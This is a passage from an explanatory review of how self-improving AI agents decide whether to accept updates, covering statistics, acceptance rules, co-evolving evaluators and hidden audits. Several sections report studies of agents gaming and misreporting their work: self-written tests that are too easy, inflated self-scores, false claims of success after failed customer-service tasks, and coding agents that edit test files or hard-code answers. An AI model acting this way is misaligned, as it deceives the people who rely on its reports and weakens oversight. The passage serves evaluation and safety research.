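In this method, the model supplied the probabilities and the practice example. People chose everything else, including the trigger, the threshold, and the training settings. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that most self-improving agents follow fixed loops like this one, and that these loops will eventually limit their improvement. They think an agent can only keep improving if it evaluates its own learning, which means assessing what it can and cannot do, planning what to learn and how, and judging whether the plan worked.

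A self-improvement procedure that suits one kind of task can fail on another. Fine-tuning on successful reasoning, for example, works for maths problems but may not teach a robot fine motor control. A procedure can also stop suiting the agent as it improves. For example, the generation-verification gap, which is how much better an agent is at checking answers than at producing them, shrinks as training goes on.

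Liu and van der Schaar's case studies differ in how much the agent decides. STaR, a 2022 method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful reasoning, leaves these decisions to people. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and picks its own next task. It outperformed a version that followed an expert's curriculum. But Voyager learns every skill in the same way, and Liu and van der Schaar found few systems, if any, that revise how they learn.

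Voyager's success supports letting agents choose what to practise. It is weaker evidence for letting them judge whether the practice worked, because Minecraft itself records which items a player has made. Liu and van der Schaar call their observations preliminary and warn that an agent with full control of its learning could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people want. They therefore favour sharing the decisions between people and agents.

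### Proof, track record or test score

An agent that has produced a changed version of itself (the candidate) needs a reason to prefer it to the version in use (the incumbent). Proof is the strictest possible standard. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine searches for proofs while it does its ordinary work, starting from axioms that describe its hardware, code and environment, and the utility it is meant to maximise. The proof has to show that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search, since further search might find a better rewrite. The rewrite can change any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

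A proof, unlike a good score on a small test, cannot be due to luck, but it is only as reliable as its axioms. If the axioms describe the environment incorrectly, the machine can prove that a harmful change is beneficial.

The success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber and colleagues developed in the 1990s, relies on a track record instead. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t₁, t₂, … be the times of the changes still in force, oldest first. At each checkpoint the algorithm requires

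R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < …

The average reward since each surviving change must be higher than the average since the previous surviving change. If it isn't, the algorithm undoes changes one at a time, starting with the latest, until the condition holds.

Suppose an agent earns 100 points in its first 100 hours. It then makes change A and earns 150 points in the next 100 hours, then makes change B and earns 120 points in the 100 hours after that. At hour 300 it has averaged 1.23 points an hour since the start, 1.35 since A, and 1.20 since B. The algorithm therefore undoes B and keeps A. It checks A again at every later checkpoint, so it will undo a change that helps for a day but then does harm for a month.

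The time an agent spends learning and testing counts too, so a change has to improve results enough to make up for the time it took to find. Judging changes by the agent's track record means comparing different periods. If the bugs happened to be easier after change A, A will look better than it is. The agent also has to use a change before it can judge it, and reverting to the old code does not restore a customer record that the new code deleted.

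Most current systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, run each version on a set of tasks and compare the scores. This tests the versions under the same conditions, and it can be done before anyone depends on the new one. But any finite set of tasks gives only an estimate of how good a version is.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose the incumbent succeeds about half the time and the candidate is really 5 points better. The number of independent tasks each version needs is roughly

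n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the success rate and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.05, n is about 1,570.

Many agent benchmarks are much smaller than that. With 100 tasks per version, the same test would detect a 5-point gain only about 11% of the time. A simpler rule is to keep whichever version scores higher, but this would accept a candidate that is 5 points worse about 22% of the time.

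Running both versions on the same tasks greatly reduces noise in the comparison, because tasks that both pass or both fail don't add any. If only the candidate succeeds on 10% of tasks and only the incumbent on 5%, about 470 shared tasks are enough to detect the difference. The tasks still have to be independent. Ten attempts at one bug, or ten bugs in one project, provide less information than ten unrelated bugs.

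An acceptance rule also has to cover unclear results, which are most results when tests are small. Keeping the current version in these cases rejects many small improvements. Accepting any change that isn't clearly worse lets small losses build up. Twenty accepted changes that each lower the score by one point would leave the agent 20 points worse, even though no single drop was large enough to notice. Comparing each candidate with a much older version as well as the latest one would reveal this drift.

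### The best of many candidates

Agents usually try many changes and keep the one that scores highest, which makes chance more of a problem. Suppose an agent produces 20 candidates that all succeed 50% of the time and scores each on 100 tasks, with independent errors. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 59% on average, 9 points above its true success rate. If all the candidates face the same tasks, they share some of the error and the exaggeration is smaller.

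Testing the winner on new tasks removes the exaggeration, and its expected score is 50% again. An agent can therefore pick a winner with a small test and save a large, unused test for deciding whether to accept it.

Without a fresh test, the acceptance rule has to account for the number of attempts. The test above wrongly declares an equally good candidate better 2.5% of the time. With 20 such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% if their errors are independent. Dividing the permitted error rate by 20 brings that chance back to at most 2.5%, but raises the number of tasks needed per version from 1,570 to about 3,000.

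The same problem builds up over an agent's lifetime. One solution is to set a total allowance for false acceptances, say 5%, and let the first update use half of it, the second update use half of what remains, and so on. The tenth update has an allowance of about 0.005% and needs about 4,500 tasks per version to detect a 5-point gain. Pu and colleagues describe two published methods: SGM, which also divides an error allowance among updates, and PACE, which limits false acceptance when a system tests a candidate adaptively.

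These calculations hold only if the agent has not learned from the test. If it sees which tasks it failed, edits itself, and takes the same test again, its score will partly reflect what it has learned about those tasks. Even an accept or reject decision reveals a little about a hidden test, so the test gradually becomes less reliable with repeated use.

### When good and bad updates look alike

More tasks reduce chance error, but they don't help if good and bad updates produce much the same evidence. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit that applies to any acceptance rule.

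Let P₊ be the distribution of the evidence when a candidate is at least as good as the incumbent, and P₋ its distribution when the candidate is worse. An acceptance rule picks a set of results, S, that lead to acceptance. It falsely rejects a good candidate with probability α = 1 − P₊(S) and falsely accepts a bad one with probability β = P₋(S). Adding the two gives

α + β = 1 − [P₊(S) − P₋(S)]

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value the bracket can take for any choice of S. Therefore

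α + β ≥ 1 − TV

If the distance is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, so at least one of them is 40% or more.

For example, suppose an agent's own tests pass 95% of its good updates and 75% of its bad ones. If only one in five proposed updates is good and the agent accepts every update that passes, about 24% of the accepted updates will be good, which is hardly better than the 20% it would get by accepting everything.

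Asking the model to think harder about the same test results cannot increase the distance, because a rule based on its conclusions is still based on those results. New evidence, such as the test for 1 March 1900, can increase it. Guo and colleagues similarly tried a sealed audit, a hidden evaluation that returns only accept or reject.

The limit matters only where the visible evidence barely differs between good and bad updates. If the distance is close to 1, the bound allows both error rates to be close to zero. Guo and colleagues state that the limit does not make an agent's own evidence useless in general. Self-written tests that run real code can be very informative when the agent understands the task.

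### Why an accurate evaluator can misrank updates

An evaluator can be accurate overall and still fail on the particular changes an agent proposes. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, use the term Improvement Fidelity for the property an acceptance rule needs: a change that looks better to the evaluator should still be better after deployment. For an incumbent π and a candidate π′, this means comparing

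Δ_V = V(π′) − V(π) with Δ* = J(π′) − J(π)

where V is the evaluator's score and J is actual performance in deployment. The two differences should have the same sign and should rank the candidates in the same order.

Their proof that overall accuracy is not enough uses 100 versions of an agent whose true quality rises in equal steps from 0 to 1. An evaluator scores them all perfectly, except that it swaps the scores of two neighbours. Its average error is only 0.0002, and its ranking is almost perfect. But if the agent is using the better of those two versions and proposes switching to the worse one, the evaluator will approve, and if the process always proposes this change, the evaluator will be wrong every time.

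Small edits produce candidates very close to the incumbent, so even small evaluator errors can lead to the wrong choice between them. If an evaluator's score for every version is within ε of the truth, its estimate of the difference between two versions can be off by as much as 2ε. For example, an evaluator that is never wrong by more than 3 points can mistake a 5-point loss for a gain. Developers should therefore check an evaluator on pairs of versions that the agent actually proposes, as well as on a broad sample.

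Deploying an update can also change the conditions it was tested under. For example, opponents adjust when a poker player adopts a new strategy. In experiments with Leduc, a simplified form of poker, Wang and colleagues found that 2.5% of the changes their evaluator favoured were harmful when opponents adapted for one step, and 51.7% were harmful when they adapted for eight. They also examined 90 sets of candidates from Leduc, an even simpler poker game called Kuhn, and a collection of multi-agent games called Melting Pot. In 51 of the sets, none of the evaluator's top choices was best after deployment.

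Testing every candidate under realistic conditions often takes too many resources. Wang and colleagues' method, PIVOT-KG, chooses the tests most likely to change the decision. Suppose candidate A has an estimated gain of 12 points, give or take 1, B has 11, give or take 5, and C has 3, give or take 2. Testing B is the most useful because B could easily turn out to be better than A, while testing C would almost certainly not change the decision.

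The method's results were mixed. In a driving simulator with eight candidates and a budget for testing four, the average loss from picking the wrong candidate was 0.0055 with the method and 0.0435 when the tests were chosen at random. The method also helped in Leduc but made almost no difference in Kuhn, and in Melting Pot its effect ranged from clear benefit to clear harm depending on the setting. All the experiments used simulated games and traffic. They show that an apparent improvement can reverse after deployment, but not how often this happens to coding agents.

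### Evaluators that change with the agent

A fixed evaluator can also become too easy to satisfy. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) evolved agents that write scientific papers, using a language-model reviewer to accept or reject each paper. When the reviewer was kept the same throughout, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so the score could no longer show whether a new writer was better.

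Their system therefore evolves the reviewers as well. The search runs in stages called epochs, and within each epoch a single frozen reviewer scores all the writers. Meanwhile, the system creates new reviewers and scores them on a fixed set of papers that people have already accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a new reviewer replaces the current one only if it scores higher on that set. The system doesn't choose reviewers by the scores they give the current writers, because standards would soon fall.

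The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each reviewer's accuracy, the 5th percentile of a probability distribution based on its results so far. A reviewer that gets 9 out of 10 papers right has an estimate of about 64%, while one that gets 85 out of 100 right has about 78%. The second would win despite its lower raw score. Using this estimate makes a reviewer less likely to take over after a short lucky streak.

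When the reviewer changes, the system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. Otherwise, a writer scored by a lenient reviewer would keep an unfair advantage over one scored by a strict reviewer. In a run that kept the old scores, the reviewers eventually stopped changing and the search kept returning to the same agents.

The reviewers illustrate the problem with overall accuracy. A search with a fixed evaluator produced a reviewer that agreed with human decisions on 88% of held-out papers but accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues then collected AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of AI-written ones, but its agreement with human decisions was lower, at 80%. Equal acceptance rates would be right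 only if the two groups of papers were equally good, and nobody knows whether they were because no people reviewed the AI-written papers.

A panel of four reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers by writers from this search, compared with 21.8% for writers from the search with a fixed evaluator, which cost about the same. Each reviewer accepted more, including the three from other systems, so the writers had not merely learned to satisfy their own reviewer. However, all four reviewers were language models, which may favor the same features in a paper.

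The evidence from coding is weaker. With a co-evolving code reviewer, the best agent solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, compared with 21 (75.0%) for the fixed-evaluator search. A difference of two tasks is well within the range of chance. In proof writing, the evolved agent scored 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed system. Without the co-evolved grader, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08.

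Iacob and colleagues prove that if every reviewer's measured accuracy is within η of its true accuracy, a replacement can be at most 2η worse than the reviewer it replaces. If measurements can be off by 5 points, the replacement could therefore be up to 10 points worse. The guarantee also covers accuracy only on human-written papers like those in the fixed set. And because many reviewers compete on the same 100 validation papers, the winner's measured accuracy is likely to be higher than its true accuracy.

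## Experiments in which agents assess their own progress

Researchers can test how well an agent judges its own progress by hiding one evaluation from it. They then compare the result the agent reports or measures for itself with its score on the hidden evaluation. The difference is the self-assessment gap. Some papers call a large gap self-deception, but one can arise without any intent to deceive. For example, the calendar agent with the wrong leap-year rule can mistakenly report that its dates are correct.

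*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 10 reported both the score that guided the system and an independent score for the same rounds. Chen and colleagues also point out that the gap between the two scores can be measured only if they share a scale. If one is a pass rate and the other is points in a video game, a researcher can see whether they move in different directions but cannot subtract one from the other.

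### Programs that passed their own tests and played badly

Guo and colleagues had seven language models write programs to play five Atari video games. Each run began with a weak program and a set of tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read the current code and its test results, and could then rewrite the program and the tests. The researchers measured the final program's performance in 30 hidden playthroughs, under conditions slightly different from those the model knew. For example, the game sometimes repeated the previous action.

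All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, yet 15 of them did worse than random play in the hidden playthroughs. GPT-5.5's programs scored perfectly on their own tests in all five games, but its Seaquest program earned no points, while random play earns about 68.

Six of the 15 were Pong programs that lost every point, scoring −21. Random play scores only slightly better, at −20.7, so these programs had learned nothing, rather than something harmful. Some of the gap may also come from the altered conditions, which the models were not told about. Even so, a near-perfect self-score did not rule out a program doing worse than chance.

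An agent can end up with a bad program because it never finds a good one, as in Pong, or because it finds one and then overwrites it. In one run of Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball against a wall of bricks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a program that scored 17.6. Later edits lowered the score to 7.5. The model then found a program that scored 18.1 but finished with one that scored 12.2. Nearly all of its self-tests passed throughout. An acceptance rule could have kept the better program, but it can't help when the model never produces a good one.

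### What the sealed audit added

The sealed audit developed by Guo and colleagues is an acceptance rule that relies on hidden playthroughs, separate from those in the final evaluation. It scores both the incumbent and the candidate. If b is the incumbent's score and c the candidate's, the system accepts the candidate when

c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|)

where ρ is a permitted percentage loss and δ_min a minimum allowance in points. With ρ at 10% and δ_min at 1, for example, a candidate could replace an incumbent that scored 14 if it scored at least 12.6. If it scores less, the system restores the old program together with the old tests. The model learns only whether the system accepted its change.

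This non-regression rule accepts a candidate unless it is clearly worse than the incumbent. It lets small improvements through, but it can also let small losses build up.

In Breakout, the audit raised the average final score of all six models tested. Gemini-3-Flash went from 7.9 to 30.0, close to the human reference score of 30.5. Two attempts to constrain the self-written tests were much less effective, and each lowered the final score for four of the six models. One allowed the model to make its tests stricter but never easier, though stricter tests can still cover the wrong situations. The other required each program to beat a trivial baseline.

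Five models did worse when shown their audit scores, and the sixth did no better, which suggests that hiding the scores helps. But each average comes from only three runs, and the runs varied widely. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro averaged 35.1 with the audit, and its best and worst runs were 52 points apart.

Some methods in these comparisons may also have tried more programs than others, so Guo and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in Breakout with the same number of proposals for each method. The middle column shows a system that also restored the old version after a bad result, but used the model's own tests to judge the result.

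| | No protection | Rollback based on self-tests | Sealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average final score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Average loss since the best round | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The sealed audit doubled the average score, a gain of 7.7 points, but rollback based on self-tests achieved 6.2 of those points. Adding back the points lost after each peak shows that all three methods found programs of similar quality, with average peak scores of 14.6, 14.4 and 15.8, but the unprotected models did not keep their best programs.

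This weakens the conclusion that self-written tests are unreliable. They were a poor measure of how well a program played, but they blocked most of the harmful changes. The audit's remaining advantage of 1.5 points could easily be chance. In the earlier Breakout experiment, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.2 with rollback based on its own tests, compared with 19.9 here. The different number of proposals may explain part of the gap, but when a method's results vary this much between experiments, many more runs are needed to distinguish it from a close rival.

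The audit is hidden from the agent, but it still covers a finite sample of playthroughs, so it can also favor the wrong program. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the system accepted a program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while real performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, which scored between 5.7 and 8.0 in the audit. These rejections avoided several large losses, but the system had already discarded its best program.

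### Tests that are too easy to pass

In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found that language models wrote easy tests for themselves in more practical work. The models built agents for tasks such as checking supplier invoices and rebooking flights. Each model interviewed a simulated business user, wrote the agent, and then wrote its own small benchmark and used it to improve the agent. The researchers tested the finished agents on separate cases.

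In 86 of 132 builds, the agent reached a nearly perfect score on the model's own benchmark, usually by the second or third evaluation. In 26 builds it did so on the first, which left little room for the score to improve. The benchmarks had a median of only 7.5 examples. An agent that handles 90% of cases correctly has a 43% chance of passing all eight in a random sample, so a perfect score on such a small test is weak evidence that the agent is reliable, even if the examples are fair.

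Srivastava and colleagues followed 24 attempted improvements by Claude Opus 4.8, excluding builds whose first self-score was already perfect. The self-score rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points per build and the hidden score by 3.2, so the model's own tests overstated its progress about fivefold. In the invoice task, a single change raised the self-score by 54.9 points but did not change the hidden score.

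The self-score was more reliable for the direction of a change than for its size. When the self-score and the hidden score both changed, they moved in the same direction 10 times out of 11. In another six cases the self-score rose while the hidden score stayed flat, so most of the mistaken acceptances wasted effort but did no measurable harm. This fits the equal-budget comparison in Breakout, where self-written tests were better for comparing two versions than for grading either one.

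The models still gained little from testing themselves. Across 252 builds by three models, the self-improvement stage made no detectable difference to the final agents, though the estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' own scaffold, the estimated effect was a loss of 9.4 points, with a range from a loss of 21.0 to a gain of 2.2.

Chance can produce some of these apparent gains, as when an agent keeps the best of many candidates. Chen and colleagues consider a system that tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps each one that scores higher than the current version. If the errors in the scores are independent, the system will accept about four changes on average, and its self-score will rise with each one.

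An agent can use its own tests to avoid mistaking a lucky result for progress. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an agent edits its own weights and compares the edited copy with its previous version on the same tasks with the same random seeds. The system labels any difference within two standard errors as noise. This check does not help if the tasks are unrepresentative.

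### A signup page whose visitors the agent could not see

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent was asked to edit a website so that more visitors signed up. More tests would not have helped it, because the files it was editing did not show how visitors would respond.

A program simulated the visitors, using a formula to calculate the number of signups from four properties of the site: whether it had a clear signup button, how large the page was, how many steps signing up took, and how long the text was. The researchers confirmed at the start of every run that the agent could not access this program or its records.

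One experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. In the first, the agent's own claim was enough. In the second, a stronger model read the complete files, the latest edits and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt included a request for evidence, an instruction to reject by default, and a warning that plausible decorations could reduce signups. The third method kept a change only if simulated signups rose. Each method had three runs of six cycles, starting from an average of 33.3 signups.

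| Who decided | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Average signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 18 | 56% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model reading the files | 9 | 44% | 86.7 |
| Simulated signups | 8 | 0%, by definition | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought none, so its claims were no help in telling good changes from bad ones. In one run, its first three edits fixed obvious problems and raised signups from 33 to 104. It then added praise from customers, an email box and a testimonial. Each of these edits looked like standard good practice, but each reduced signups, which ended at 91.

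The stronger model did somewhat better, accepting 5 of 8 real improvements and 4 of 10 harmful changes, so 44% of the changes it accepted made the site worse. It approved a redesigned opening section as clean and easy to use, but signups fell by 23. Being stricter would not have solved this, because the model was already rejecting three of the eight improvements. It could read the page's length and layout in the files, but not how visitors would react to them. The error bound for acceptance rules applies here because good and bad changes looked much alike in the files.

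The experiment's design guaranteed the external gate's score of zero errors, because the gate accepted a change only when simulated signups rose, and Park and Choi counted an error only when an accepted change failed to raise them. The signup count was also a narrow measure of success. Removing an email verification step raised the count, but the stronger model had rejected that change because it would let in unverified signups, and a real business might well reject it too.

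A second task provides better evidence about the cause. The site now had to meet five written requirements that anyone could check in the files, including a form, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. With the same kind of access as before, the stronger model made no errors. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the model saw only part of the files, 17% of the changes it accepted had brought no improvement. The agent's own claims were still wrong half the time because this method never compared them with the requirements.

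The signups experiment also tested how much the agent gained from seeing the signup figures. The final average was 113.0 when the external gate returned the figures along with its decision, and 110.0 when it returned only the decision. Like the sealed audit, the gate seems to have worked mainly by refusing bad changes.

These results come from a pilot with one agent model, one judge and three runs per method. The 44% is four changes out of nine, and a different formula for the simulated visitors would have produced a different number. Park and Choi disclose that they changed their definition of an error to include harmful changes, which the original wording had left out. Under the original definition, none of the methods would have had any errors on the signup task. They began the work after watching a commercial service run an agent for six weeks. The agent's loop accepted all 57 cycles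 it evaluated, while traffic, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

### Declaring success after failing

When an agent works for customers, a mistaken claim of success can do immediate harm, because a customer who is told a refund is coming has no reason to ask again. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) called such claims false successes and looked for them in 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The benchmark checks whether the database ended in the right state, regardless of what the agent told the customer.

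Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 times. In 616 of these failures (36%), the agent claimed in its final message that the work was done. In another 44%, the agent admitted it could not finish or handed the task over to a person, and the remaining messages were unclear. Advani sorted the messages by searching for phrases such as "has been processed" and "I cannot". A human check of 200 cases confirmed 91.5% of the labels.

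GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, did so in 79%. It often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The agents succeeded in most runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all such claims would be false.

In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Among failed runs with a recorded status, 75.8% were recorded as "success". The agents used older models such as GPT-4o. Advani excluded two agent designs that never recorded a failure, so the figure covers only designs that sometimes did.

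Agents may be less likely to claim false success when the user can check the result, such as whether a phone works. In the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, where only the agent could change the records, false success made up 45% to 48% of failures. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check things, it made up 3%. But telecom was the only such setting, and its tasks differ from airline bookings in many other ways.

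Advani then asked five language models to spot the false successes. No judge scored above 0.65 on AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5. Advani attributes the low scores to confident wording, because judges rated runs that ended with assertive language as more complete.

The agent's wording can explain only part of the judges' poor performance. Removing the agent's final message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC, which measures how well a judge ranks the runs, from 0.58 to 0.64. Removing everything the agent wrote gave 0.61, and supplying the full task specification, including the expected actions, gave 0.63. With the specification, the judges could compare the tools' output with what should have happened, but they still did poorly. A stricter cut-off would not have helped, because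 AUROC does not depend on the cut-off.

The records did contain usable clues. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on runs with known outcomes, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and its accuracy dropped sharply when it was moved between airline and retail tasks. It had learned the wording typical of failed runs in one line of business. This is useful for choosing which runs a person should review, but it does not establish whether, for example, a refund went through.

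The judges did even worse on AppWorld, where the best score was 0.54. Missing evidence may account for much of this result, because the judges there saw only the sequence of calls the agent made to other software.

### When reading the code is enough

A model can also be very good at assessing another agent's work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and made cheating easy. The agents could open and edit the file of test cases, which let them copy the expected answers into their programs or change the tests. The researchers kept some tests hidden and had language models read each problem and the final code.

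On problems with clear instructions and correct tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors in the cases the researchers reviewed. GPT-5 made one, mistaking an adjustable number in a legitimate program for a shortcut. Most of the other judges also made few errors. The sample contained only 12 confirmed positive cases among 308 submissions, too few to rank the better judges. The researchers also did not review every submission that passed all their checks, so they may have missed some cheating.

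Hidden tests did not always distinguish programs that took shortcuts from those that did not. Claude Code wrote three programs that passed all the visible and hidden tests using a rule of thumb that did not solve the problem in general. For example, a program might solve small inputs correctly and return 0 for every large one. Hidden tests catch this only if they include a large input whose answer is not 0, but a reader can see the shortcut in the code. Hidden tests also wrongly flagged programs that took no shortcut but were too slow or missed an unusual case.

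The judge in *EvilGenie* had an easier task than the judges in the other experiments. It had to decide whether a program took a shortcut, not whether it was correct, and an honest but wrong solution counted as legitimate. The program was also short enough to read in full. Gabor and colleagues expect large codebases to be harder, citing earlier work in which judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench than on short contest problems. On nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests, the judges and the researchers disagreed more often about what counted as cheating.

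### Telling the causes apart

An agent's report can be wrong for several reasons that need different remedies. The calendar agent's report on fixing the weekdays for 1900 could be wrong for any of these reasons.

| Cause | What the calendar agent does | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Reads its patch but cannot run it | The program's actual output |
| Shared mistake | Writes a test that expects the same wrong weekday | An expected answer from a reliable calendar |
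| Easy tests | Tests only dates after 2000 | Dates from a wider range of years |
| Lenient judging | Sees a test fail and reports that the bug is fixed | A rule that the test result decides |

The second signup task is the clearest case of missing evidence causing a judge's errors, because the errors vanished once the files contained everything the judge needed. *Verify by Doing* applies the same remedy by having its Evaluator open the finished workbook instead of reading the agent's account of it. A plausible reading of the customer-service results is that the judge failed to use the evidence it had, a problem that more evidence would not fix. Rubric judges that give credit for criteria a response only half meets have a similar weakness.

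Leniency is the easiest cause to test for. A lenient judge accepts too much, so raising the standard should remove more bad changes than good ones. The agent's claims about the signup page fit this description, since it never reported a failure. The stronger model both accepted bad changes and rejected good ones, and a higher standard would have made it reject more of the real improvements.

The Atari experiment does not show whether the model's tests covered too few situations or whether the model misunderstood the game and built the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests. Scoring the final programs on a larger set of tests written by the same model would help to distinguish these explanations. If the programs still passed, a shared misunderstanding would be more likely.

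Shared mistakes can also mislead the researchers, because the evaluation they keep hidden may contain the same error. Chen and colleagues write b for the amount by which the agent's judge overrates a version, and λ for how far the hidden evaluation shares that bias. If the other errors average out, then

measured gain − true gain = λ · (b_final − b_start)

Suppose the judge overrates long answers, and the agent's answers grow until their length adds 10 points to the judge's score. A hidden evaluation with λ = 0.6 will then overstate the agent's improvement by 6 points, even if the agent has never seen the questions. With λ = 0, the extra length will not inflate the measured improvement.

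Choosing a judge from another company does not guarantee a low λ. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which a model trained against its own verdicts. Its judge accepted more and more answers, but accuracy measured against a hidden answer key stayed the same. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. Estimating λ requires a reference that does not share the bias, such as an answer key, a program that checks the result, or a panel of experts whose agreement with one another has been measured.
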